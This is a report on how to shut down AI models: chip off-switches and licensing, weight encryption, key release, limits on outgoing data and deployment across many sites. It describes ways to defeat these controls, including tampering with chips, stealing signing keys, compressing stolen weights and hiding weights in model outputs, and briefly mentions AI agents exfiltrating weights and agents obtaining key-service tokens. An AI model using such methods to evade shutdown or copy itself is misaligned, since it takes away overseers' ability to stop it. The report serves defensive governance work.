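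Petrie infers from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100, a widely used accelerator, already has the most important security features: firmware signature checks, protection against reloading older firmware, and some tamper-resistant memory. Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a sturdier version six months, and deployment a year, including to chips already sold. Governments could compel owners to install the update or make it a condition of buying more chips.

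The weakness of this design is that every chip relies on the same firmware. If the manufacturer releases one faulty version, owners who decline later updates can exploit the flaw indefinitely. Anyone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could load firmware with no licence check. Petrie expects licensing to be easier to build than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced for gaming cards in 2021, because the chip doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of work. The mining limit is a less encouraging precedent for security, because within weeks Nvidia mistakenly released a driver that removed the limit from one of its cards.

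### Thousands of small switches

Petrie's 2025 design addresses this weakness by replacing the single check with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each controls something the chip needs in order to work, such as a junction that sends data left or right.

A block's usage allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a random number as a challenge, which the chip's owner passes to the authoriser. If the authoriser approves, it signs the number and sends it back as the licence. The block verifies the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit, and then increases its allowance. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing its essential function, and calculations that depend on it fail.

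Attackers usually have the advantage over a security system because they need to succeed only once. Petrie argues that this design gives the defender the advantage, because an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without breaking the circuits beside them.

The blocks take up little room. Most of each one is the circuit that verifies signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate, that is 36,000 transistors, and Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. (This is a share of transistors, which is only a rough guide to area, and the extra wiring could complicate the chip's layout.)

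The random challenge prevents reuse of old licences, which would work again only if a block happened to generate the same number twice. Petrie estimates that a million chips, renewing each block's licence twice a day for five years, would use about 36 trillion licences. That total fits 10,000 blocks a chip, although the paper's footnote gives 1,000, which would make it 3.6 trillion. A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so even with the larger total, the chance that a new challenge matches any earlier one is about one in 10²⁵.

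Issuing the licences may be harder than checking them. Renewing licences twice a day for a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would take 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second. Hourly renewal would take about 2.8 million a second. Computers can produce signatures this fast, but the authoriser must also guard its private key closely, which is harder when the key is spread across many fast machines. A cleverer scheme might let one signature cover a whole chip, but the blocks would probably have to be larger.

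The challenges also have to be sent out of the data centre. Ten thousand of them come to 160 kilobytes a chip, so a site with 100,000 accelerators would send out 16 gigabytes at each renewal. Petrie's figure is about 10 kilobytes a chip, which is closer to what 1,000 blocks would need, but the paper warns that even this may worry operators who keep their data centres offline. Random numbers look like encrypted data, so an inspector could not easily tell whether somebody was smuggling out part of a model. However, a chip that sent stolen data instead of its real challenges would receive no usable licence and would soon halt.

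### How people might defeat it

Chip security normally protects an owner from outsiders. With an off-switch, the attacker may be the owner, who has the chip on a bench and plenty of time. The attacks that Petrie considers fall into a few broad classes:

- An owner might look for a way to compute that avoids the checks. The defence is to audit the chip's layout and make sure that several blocks control every useful path.
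- An owner might disturb or physically alter the circuits. Having thousands of blocks makes this laborious, and placing them right beside essential circuits means that a slip ruins the chip.
- Somebody might tamper with the design or manufacture. Auditors can examine the final design and take apart a sample of finished chips.
- Somebody might break the cryptography. A chip can carry several kinds of block, so that one discovery doesn't unlock them all.

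One of Petrie's alternative blocks uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows, and each challenge requires 50 of them. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits and would have to guess roughly 25 at a time. At one guess a second, trying every combination takes about a year. These blocks would use monthly licences so that the secret lasts five years. This would not delay an ordinary shutdown, since the chip fails when its blocks with daily licences reach zero, but an attacker who had defeated those blocks could keep using the chip for up to a month.

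Anyone who stole the authoriser's private key could issue unlimited licences. If somebody destroyed every copy of the key, all the chips would halt permanently once their allowances ran out. Backups protect against loss, but each one is another copy that could be stolen. Petrie recommends requiring several parties to cooperate to use the key, and giving different batches of chips different keys.

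The design is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. This makes sense as a defence against secret training projects, which need many chips, but it is poorly suited to shutdown because a single copy of a model may need only eight. An attacker who ruined a hundred chips for every eight unlocked could still keep a copy running.

### How quickly a licence can stop a model

Petrie suggests making licences valid for days, so that operators have time to restore communications after a network failure or, if necessary, bring the files in on a storage device. Chips could then keep running for days after new licences are withheld, so an operator who wants to shut a model down within an hour needs another method.

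Shorter licences would make the stop faster but cause more needless halts, as with any expiring permission. An outage at the authoriser could halt every chip that uses it, including chips unrelated to the model in question.

A licence's length in days is only approximate, because the security blocks count operations. A chip left switched on but idle keeps its allowance, so it could start a replica months later, after everyone assumed the licences had run out. A meter that counts hours would prevent this, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner could not slow down.

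Offline licensing also acts on chips instead of models. If the authoriser withholds licences from a cloud company's accelerators, every customer's work on them stops. A thief could still run a stolen model on licensed accelerators rented from an ordinary cloud company. Petrie mentions licences that would permit only particular weights as a subject for future work.

| Measure | Licences in firmware | Security blocks |
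|---|---|---|
| Reach | Chips that can take the update, including many already sold | New chips only, in any location |
| Stop time | A week or more, depending on stored licences | Days, if the chip stays busy |
| Reliability | One flaw in the firmware could unlock many chips | Probably better, but untested |
| Cost | Halts all work on the chip | Halts all work on the chip, and takes years to introduce |

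The mechanism is therefore a backstop against stolen or diverted chips, of which there are many. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. A smuggled chip with an off-switch would halt within days unless somebody lied to the authoriser to get it a licence. Inspectors could make lying riskier by counting the chips on unannounced visits.

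Licensing may be most useful combined with a power cut. In both of Petrie's designs, a chip loses its remaining allowance when it loses power. If staff open the breakers at a site and the authoriser stops issuing licences, the replicas halt at once, and chips with security blocks cannot compute again until people decide to license them, even if someone closes the breakers. This satisfies both halves of the definition of shutdown for every chip at the site that has a security block. Chips with the firmware version could restart if they had spare licences in memory.

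The same feature slows recovery from ordinary power failures. A site with 100,000 accelerators would need a billion new signatures to resume full service. An authoriser built to sign 230,000 a second would take about 72 minutes to produce them, even if it did nothing else.

### What exists now

Both of Petrie's licensing designs exist only on paper. The 2025 design relies on compact circuits for signatures and random numbers that other engineers have developed, but Petrie did not build a security block.

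Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a more ambitious proposal. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (2025), Aarne and Petrie describe a "guarantee processor" attached to each accelerator. It would let outsiders verify what the chip has done or will do, and a tamper-resistant enclosure would protect it. Companies already make security modules and enclosures that could supply some of the parts. Aarne and Petrie doubt that rival governments could rely on commercial versions, because chip companies hurry to release products and buyers can't easily judge their security. They think the enclosure in particular may need a new design, because engineers understand physical defences less well than cryptography.

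Several components of an off-switch are already on sale. Many chips check their firmware's signature at start-up and will not run without a valid one. Intel's On Demand scheme sells customers licences that unlock certain functions of a processor. It is the closest commercial equivalent to offline licensing that O'Gara and colleagues identify, but charging for functions is easier than halting a chip against its owner's will.

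Location checks are the most advanced of these controls. Nvidia introduced tracking software for data-centre GPUs in December 2025 and said that it contained no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling* (2025). On 30 November 2026, the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out accelerators) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and works from server data and signal delays.

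Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that CSET puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best. That distance changes a signal's round trip by only a third of a millisecond, so the accuracy will be hard to improve over the ordinary internet. The checks can show that a chip has left Singapore for China. Someone trying to cut the power would learn at best which city the chip is in, and people on the ground would still have to find the building.

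### Replacing the chips already in use

Accelerators without an off-switch will remain in data centres for years after the first chips with one go on sale. Petrie cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, if every new chip had an off-switch from a certain date and nobody retired older chips, the share of computing power from chips without one would halve every ten months, falling to 10% after 33 months and 1% after 66.

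Designing the hardware comes first. Petrie's 2024 paper, drawing on the CNAS report, allows two to four years for this.

| Share of computing power with an off-switch | Time after first sales | Time after a decision to build it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 months | 3–5 years |
| 90% | 2.8 years | 5–7 years |
| 99% | 5.5 years | 7.5–9.5 years |

Slightly faster growth would hardly change the estimate. If the total stock doubled every nine months, the 90% mark would come three months sooner. A slowdown would change it much more. If the stock took 20 months to double, reaching 90% would take five and a half years from the first sales. Reaching 90% would also take longer if manufacturers kept selling older models alongside the new ones, as they usually do.

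These percentages make the mechanism look more effective than it is, because they rise mostly as new chips are added. The old chips remain until their owners scrap them, and a model small enough to run on eight of them can still do so. If accelerators last five years, the last ones without an off-switch would be retired seven to nine years after the decision to build off-switches into new chips.

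A firmware update could cover many existing chips much sooner, but each chip designer would have to write its own. Anthropic's models run on chips from several designers, so an off-switch only in Nvidia's chips could not shut down many of the models' replicas.

### Safeguard or security hole

The governance case starts from the fact that chips are physical. Anyone can copy software and data, but only a handful of companies make advanced accelerators. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to a figure quoted by O'Gara and colleagues, so rules for them would leave nearly all other electronics alone. Supporters also argue that licences could allow looser export controls, because a government that could disable a diverted chip might let companies sell to countries it would otherwise refuse. New hardware takes years to arrive, so waiting for proof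 that it is needed would mean getting it too late.

Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It argued that these would give hackers a way in, and that there is no good secret back door.

Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to rule out kill switches in the strongest terms, though that doesn't make its argument wrong. On 31 July, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. Nvidia denied that any existed. Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials have also warned Nvidia against adding tracking features.

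Nvidia's objection is strongest against remote disabling. If a signal can halt a chip, an intruder who learns how to send it can halt thousands, perhaps in hospitals or power companies. Offline licensing is less exposed because it has no such signal, and its designers can publish how it works. To halt licensed chips, an intruder would have to block their renewals for days or destroy the authoriser's keys. Those are still new ways to fail, and a defect in the security blocks could also halt authorised chips. The objection is a good reason to design off-switches carefully, but it does not rule out all of them.

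China's worry is harder to address with engineering, because even a perfectly secure off-switch would let whoever issues the licences turn off another country's data centres. Aarne and Petrie partly accept this, and suggest that two rival blocs could each build enclosures for the other's chips. They advise against doing the same with the guarantee processor, because its designer might hide flaws in the licensing mechanism and use them to restrict the other side. They prefer to pair two processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs disagree. This could raise security from perhaps 5% of a chip's cost to 10%, which they think could be tolerable. How to share the power to issue licences is as much a political question as a technical one, and is part of the wider question of who may order a stop.

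### The Chip Security Act

The main American bill on chip security, the Chip Security Act, concerns smuggling. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*). In July, Congress moved to put it and two other export-control measures into the annual defence bill, over Beijing's objections (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

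In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The exchange was about location, so it is not evidence that Nvidia considers an off-switch practical.

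On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time (Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal, Scott's approval was the last the bills needed to join the defence package, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text.

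The version of the Chip Security Act that Representative Bill Huizenga offered to the House in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), does not require chips to have an off-switch. It gives the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" that helps establish whether anyone has diverted them illegally. The mechanism can be a periodic inspection, a trusted company's statement that all its chips are accounted for, or a location check by software. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that Commerce chooses among these options in the similar committee version, and that an owner who knows when an inspection is coming can move the evidence.

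Huizenga's text states explicitly that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or a geofence that disables a chip outside a permitted area. It also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. However, it does not prohibit Commerce from imposing these requirements. Commerce would also have to study ways of preventing unauthorised use, with a first report due within two years. It could require stronger mechanisms up to two years after completing the assessment. A future administration might read that as permission to require licensing, though chip companies would probably challenge it in court.

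Even then, the requirement would apply only to exported chips, so an American company could run a model in data centres across the United States on accelerators with no built-in off-switch.

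## Keeping the weights locked, and what locking can stop

Even an accelerator with no off-switch can't run a model without its weights. A developer can encrypt the weights, give the decryption key only to approved servers, and withhold it once people decide to stop the model. How well this works depends on where the copies are and how many are already decrypted.

### Where the copies are

A served model's weights normally exist in at least five kinds of place:

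| Place | Purpose of the copy | Does it survive a power cut? | Can it stay encrypted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master storage | The developer's reference copy | Yes | Yes |
| Regional caches | Faster loading at distant sites | Yes | Yes |
| Servers | Loading onto accelerators | On disk, yes; in memory, no | On disk, yes; in memory, only until loading |
| Accelerator memory | Running the model | No | No, because the chip computes with the numbers |
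| Backups | Recovery from accidents | Yes | Yes |

One forgotten backup is enough to restart a model, so a shutdown has full reach only if this list is complete.

A developer may have many copies and versions of its weights to lock. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it serves its main models directly and through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. Versions for national-security customers run in two classified Amazon clouds, where Anthropic said it did not monitor use. Anthropic and its customers have also fine-tuned some models, or trained them further for a particular purpose, and each of those has its own weights.

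Product names don't reliably identify which model is running. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the next edition, Fable 5 has exactly the same weights as Mythos 5 and differs only in its safeguards. Someone who halted every replica labelled "Mythos 5" would leave the same model running as Fable 5. The list should therefore identify files, for example by a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Even a slightly altered copy has a different hash, so the developer also needs a record of which models were derived from which.

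A developer can keep the list short by not sending weights to places it can't control. In its security policy for government partnerships, OpenAI accepts that some advanced models may be too risky to deploy in certain environments.

### How the lock works

Encryption protects a file on disk, but a server has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an administrator of that server could then copy them. Confidential computing deals with this by means of an enclave, a part of a machine whose memory the hardware hides even from the machine's own operating system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a reference design, which works roughly as follows:

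1. The developer encrypts the weights with one key, then encrypts that key with a second one that never leaves a key service. The encrypted weights can sit in ordinary cloud storage.
2. A server starts a small loading program inside an enclave and copies the encrypted weights into it.
3. The hardware calculates a hash of the program and signs a statement containing it. This is attestation, a cryptographic proof of what the machine is running. The statement also includes a new public key that the enclave has just created.
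4. The key service checks the signature and the hash. If it approves of both, it decrypts the first key, encrypts it again so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it back.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and loads them onto the accelerators.
6. The key service adds the request to a log.

The accelerators need protection too. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, according to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), but an ordinary processor beside it still handles the weights, so that processor also needs an enclave. Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* describes much the same sequence as the reference design, in which the key goes to a protected virtual machine only after attestation. The company that owns the server can then run the service without being able to read the model.

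OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposed going further by encrypting weights so that only particular GPUs, belonging to authorised parties, could decrypt them. A thief with the file would also need those GPUs. OpenAI called the technology nascent and expected GPU versions to have flaws, as the versions for ordinary processors had.

Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is safe. If somebody builds a leak into the loading program before the developer approves it, the program will still pass every check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that each party build the program separately from the same source code and compare the results. Physical attacks are another gap because, as Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, makers of commercial accelerators exclude them from the threats they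 design against.

### Who holds the key

The reference design allows three positions for the key service, and the safest against theft is not the best for shutdown.

The most convenient place to keep the decryption key is the developer's account with the cloud company that runs the servers. But an intruder who takes over an administrator's account there can get permission to decrypt the weights by editing one policy. OpenAI's agents obtained tokens for this sort of service in July.

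The developer can instead run the key service on its own machines. It then has to secure the connection and check attestations correctly, which is difficult engineering. In return, it gains some control over replicas in other companies' accounts. A developer that can't log in to Amazon's Bedrock servers could still refuse them a key, if the contract and the software put it in charge of issuing keys.

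The third place to keep the key is inside the enclave, so that it never leaves protected memory. This is the best defence against theft, but it is awkward for shutdown. The key is at the site that people may want to stop, so switching off the developer's own machines would not withhold it.

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. If a person has to make that connection, no server can load the model from storage without human authorisation, which largely meets the second half of the definition of shutdown. But the control plane then can't add replicas by itself when demand rises. A person could approve a fixed number of key releases each morning, which would cap the number of new replicas without requiring anyone to stay by the machine.

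The log also helps in a shutdown, because each key release identifies a server that may hold decrypted weights. Staff can work through those servers one by one. Some will have since erased their copy, and the log won't show copies made after decryption.

Most confidential computing products sold in 2026 are meant to protect customers' data rather than model weights. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the Canadian developer Cohere has adopted confidential computing so that neither it nor the cloud company can see customers' data. Google Cloud offers virtual machines that attest both the processor and the GPU, and it quotes a customer who chose them for privacy. The same hardware can lock up weights, so these products make locking cheaper.

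The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the company OPAQUE, is closer to what shutdown needs. It ties a model's weights to approved hardware, including customer-owned machines. Its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and no real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

### Replicas that are already running

A replica needs the key only when it loads. *CloakLM* (2026), a design for hiding weights in accelerator memory, explains that common serving programs keep the weights there the whole time and read them repeatedly. Withdrawing the key therefore prevents new replicas from starting but does not stop those already running.

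Suppose a developer withdraws the key while 1,000 replicas are running, and each replica crashes or restarts at random about once a week. About 867 would still be running after a day, and about 368 after a week. On average, the last one would take more than seven weeks to stop. A deployment that removes replicas every night would shrink faster, but nobody could say when the last replica would stop.

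The control plane could also bring some replicas that look stopped into service without the key, because weights left in the memory of deactivated replicas, or preloaded onto idle accelerators, are already decrypted.

There are three main ways to close the gap. One is an expiring key, where the program in the enclave has to renew its authorisation and erases both the key and the weights if it can't. This is the expiring permission described earlier, but with better enforcement, because the key service releases the key only to a program whose hash it recognises, so a version with the check deleted would never receive it. The enclave still needs a trustworthy clock. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026) likewise treats keeping the authorisation current as part of releasing a key.

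Forced reloads are simpler. Each replica discards its weights on a schedule and has to request the key again, whether or not anything is wrong. If a full restart takes ten minutes, restarting every hour reduces the deployment's capacity by 17%, and restarting once a day reduces it by 0.7%. Reloading only the weights is much faster. Loading took 5–11% of start-up time in the earlier cold-start measurements, so a reload would take 30 to 66 seconds, or 1–2% of capacity if done hourly, plus the time for decryption.

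A power cycle erases every decrypted copy in the servers' memory. When power returns, the servers have only encrypted files and must request the key. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, by the company Confidential AI, describes the key that protects a server's memory as temporary, which is why secrets that must survive a reboot need a separate service. Staff should withdraw the key before they open the breakers, because otherwise a server that restarts early could load the model again.

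| Method | What halts a running replica | Longest stop time | Cost in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the key alone | Nothing | No limit | None at first, then a slow loss of capacity |
| Hourly expiring key | The enclave erases the weights | About 71 minutes, as in the earlier example | Needless stops when the key service fails |
| Hourly reload of the weights | The replica discards its weights and gets no key | About an hour, plus time to finish work | 1–2% of capacity, and needless stops when the key service fails |
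| Power cycle | The memory loses its contents | Under a second once the right breakers open | Everything on those circuits stops and has to reload |

An operator can combine expiring keys with power cycling. The keys add little day-to-day burden, and the operator can still power-cycle the hardware if an hour is too long to wait. Neither method helps with weights that somebody has decrypted and saved to a disk outside the enclave.

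### Slowing down a theft

Locking the known copies does much less good if a thief or an AI agent can send a decrypted copy somewhere else. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes limiting how fast data can leave the places that hold weights. Because the weights are large, transferring them then takes long enough for staff to notice the unusual traffic and block it.

The minimum time to send a file out is its size divided by the permitted rate. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it at 1 gigabit a second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If the site may send out only 100 gigabytes a day, the same file takes ten days. That limit averages about 9 megabits a second, which is slower than many home connections.

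The limit has to cover the whole site. If each of 1,000 servers may send 100 gigabytes a day, together they can send a terabyte in under 15 minutes. A thief can also shrink the file first, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) points out. A tenfold reduction would cut a ten-day transfer to one day. The paper suggests limiting transfers inside the site too, for example by separating the servers that hold the weights from those that send out finished images and video.

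A site that serves customers can't set the limit near zero, because it has to send answers out. An attacker who controls a server can hide pieces of the weights in those answers by choosing words according to a secret code. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check against this. A model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A separate trusted server can use the same seed to recalculate which token the model should have picked. The two don't always agree, because machines differ slightly in their arithmetic, so an attacker can still hide data, but only in token choices that those differences could explain.

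On one open model with 30 billion parameters, the check left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for hidden data. The table applies that figure to a one-terabyte model:

| Data allowed out | Time for one terabyte without the check | Time with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 gigabytes a day | 1 day | More than 200 days |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 10 days | More than 5 years |

Rinberg and colleagues give the 200-day figure themselves. The five-year figure applies the same division to a bigger model, assuming that the slack is no larger. Their check also can't catch a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour, because the trusted server would calculate the same output.

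Companies took much longer than ten days to notice the incidents of 2026. Anthropic took until August to find its January incident, about as long as the 200 days that the check would allow. Weight thefts may be easier to spot, since staff watch for them specifically, but how well a limit on outgoing data works still depends on monitoring. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that by October 2026 a prototype on the company's live service was checking whether outputs came from a specific set of weights.

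Limits on outgoing data also interfere with other safeguards. If a site with 100,000 accelerators adopted the chip licences described earlier and renewed them twice a day, the requests alone could use 32 of the 100 gigabytes it is allowed to send.

### RAND's levels and the work since

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defined five security levels. A system at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at level 2 most opportunistic professionals. A level 3 system can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and a level 4 system most standard operations by the institutions best at hacking, chiefly those of powerful states. Level 5 could plausibly withstand most of those institutions' top-priority operations. The RAND report describes 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a company whose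 chief executive co-wrote the report.

People still usually describe security in terms of these levels, and most later work concerns the highest. In IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed a national effort to reach it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, published its draft standard a year later. The task force wants developers to have the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars.

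Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks much larger than the enclaves inside a server. Each would occupy a single building and run only approved, signed software. Hardware would cap outgoing data, and somebody would have to carry anything larger out on an encrypted disk. Accelerators might erase their secrets if they detected tampering.

This would make the list of copies much easier to keep, because weights could leave in bulk only if a person carried them out. But the draft forbids any connection between the secure network and the outside, so the network suits a model that a company uses internally for research and couldn't run one that answers the public's questions. The draft leaves measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI to later versions, although it says many of its defences should also work against such AI.

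Existing protection is well short of level 5. Anthropic's February report lists ten controls, several of which also help keep track of copies. For example, a second employee must approve access to weights, and software prevents anyone from writing them to storage outside the approved area. Sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers were out of scope. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that no leading developer can yet stop such attackers, and the company has redacted caveats on six of the ten controls.

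In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. But in October it said that it had built a prototype to test how much isolation would slow its staff, and that it would soon deploy inference systems (those that run finished models) in isolated environments. The prototype did not include matching physical security.

Until these defences exist, an operator estimating a shutdown's reach should allow for a copy that a capable state has taken without anyone noticing.

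### Preserving or destroying the weights

After a shutdown, somebody has to decide what to do with the model's weights. Preserving them makes the shutdown reversible, so people can order it on weaker evidence. It also lets investigators study the model afterwards. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require preservation. The disadvantage is that someone could steal the weights or use them to restart the model.

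Destroying the weights removes that risk only if no copy survives. OpenAI's 2024 proposals included researching remote "kill switches" that could isolate a data centre or wipe its data after a suspected break-in. Wiping one site may be sensible when intruders are already inside and other copies are safe. Wiping every copy would lose the model permanently, and a false alarm or an intruder with access to the switch could trigger that.

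Destroying a model's weights doesn't destroy the knowledge of how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a developer's methods are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can convey some of them. A company that still has its staff, data and accelerators could train a similar model again, at great expense.

Encryption offers a quicker way to destroy a model. Erasing every copy of the key, which is typically 32 bytes long, makes all the files encrypted with it useless, including backups that nobody can find. Decrypted copies are unaffected. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying the unencrypted weights left over from training once the encrypted version is ready, since they are the easiest copy to steal.

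The best arrangement for most shutdowns is probably a compromise in which the operator erases the working copies, keeps one or two encrypted files offline, and splits the key among several people. Some organisations already split the keys that underpin internet security this way. If any three of five holders can rebuild the key, a thief needs the file and three shares, and restarting the model requires three people to agree. If each share had the 5% failure rate from the earlier signing example, the chance of losing the model permanently would be about 0.12%.

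### Openly published weights

None of this works for a model whose developer has published the weights. Anyone can download the file, copy it and run it without a key. The developer can halt the replicas it runs and take down its download page, but that has no effect on copies other people already have. At 1 gigabit a second, a one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to download, so a developer that withdraws a release the next morning is too late to prevent copying.

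Copies get harder to trace over time because users fine-tune open models, compress them and publish the results. A search for the original file's hash will miss many of these versions. If 10,000 people had downloaded a model, even if investigators found 99% of them, the other 100 could still run it.

Hardware partly limits who can run an open model, because few people own the six or more large accelerators that a one-terabyte model needs. Cloud companies could refuse to run a named model, and site operators could cut power to replicas they know about. But these accelerators can be rented in many countries, and a compressed version would need fewer of them. Stopping an open model would require cooperation from nearly every company that rents out suitable chips, and even then, people who own the hardware could keep running it.

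Publishing a model's weights has almost the same effect on shutdown as a theft that everybody knows about. A developer who wants to be able to recall a model has to decide that before releasing the weights. It can still offer outsiders a lot without publishing them, such as access through an interface, or locked copies that outsiders run on their own servers with keys that expire.

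## Stopping a model that runs in many places

A developer that never publishes its weights still copies them to many data centres. A shutdown can fail at any of these sites, and much of the software that keeps the service running will try to restart anything people halt.

### Why serving spreads out

Distance from users is the most familiar reason to run a model in many places. Light in optical fibre takes at least 160 milliseconds to travel from Sydney to Virginia and back. That delay hardly matters for a written reply that takes ten seconds to produce, but people notice it when talking to a model aloud.

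Scarce electricity is probably a stronger reason now. In a funding announcement published by GIC, one of its investors, Anthropic lists agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and GPUs at SpaceX's two Colossus sites. No existing data centre could supply all of that, so Anthropic has to take capacity wherever it can get it.

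Some customers must also keep their data in a particular country or bloc. Microsoft therefore lets customers choose to have their data processed in one region, anywhere within a larger data zone such as the EU, or in any region where it has deployed the model. AWS's *Regional availability by models* describes a similar choice at Amazon and recommends the worldwide option for customers who want to save money and have no such constraint.

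Forkast, a news site, describes Anthropic's mix of suppliers as a portfolio in which no single geopolitical or supply-chain failure can halt the service. That resilience benefits customers, but somebody ordering a shutdown would want nearly the opposite.

Finally, some organisations want the model inside their own buildings, often because they don't want sensitive data to leave.

### Where the leading models run

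Cloud companies group their data centres into regions. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* lists 27 Amazon regions on six continents from which customers can use Claude. Microsoft offered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in 28 regions from the first day.

These figures count places where a customer can send a request, some of which may have no replica of the model. A request sent to Cape Town through Amazon's global service may go to any region with spare capacity. Only seven of the 27 regions can process a request without sending it elsewhere, so only those seven must have a replica. Anywhere from seven to 27 regions could therefore have replicas for that part of Amazon's service, and a region usually contains several data centres.

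The newest models have fewer regional routing options. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* lists only global and American routing for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, while the older Opus 4.6 also has European, Japanese and Asia-Pacific versions. StorageReview lists global and American options for GPT-6 Astra on Microsoft's cloud. This may mean the strongest models run at fewer sites, but global routing makes it hard to tell.

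Google goes further and installs its Gemini models on customers' premises. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes an air-gapped version, which runs on Google-supplied hardware with no outside connection, and a connected version, which runs on the customer's own hardware and was in preview in April. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* names three Singaporean government bodies, the Japanese telecoms company KDDI and Liquid C2 as early users. Cirrascale, a smaller cloud company, offers both versions to its own clients.

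There is less evidence about edge sites, which are small installations near the people or machines that use the model. The clearest case is Samsung SDS. Its chief executive told Google that the company runs Gemini locally to analyse sensor data from manufacturing.

| Kind of site | Operating | Announced or on trial |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions | Claude through 27 Amazon regions, GPT-5.6 through 28 Microsoft regions | Further regions as the cloud companies add them |
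| Other rented capacity | Colossus 1 in Memphis | 133 MW in Norway for Anthropic, and data centres that Anthropic sets up itself |
| Customers' buildings | Gemini, including disconnected installations | OpenAI's coding agent Codex on Dell equipment |
| Edge | Gemini at Samsung SDS | |
| Orbit | One Google test satellite with four chips | Up to 1 million SpaceX satellites and 51,600 from Blue Origin |

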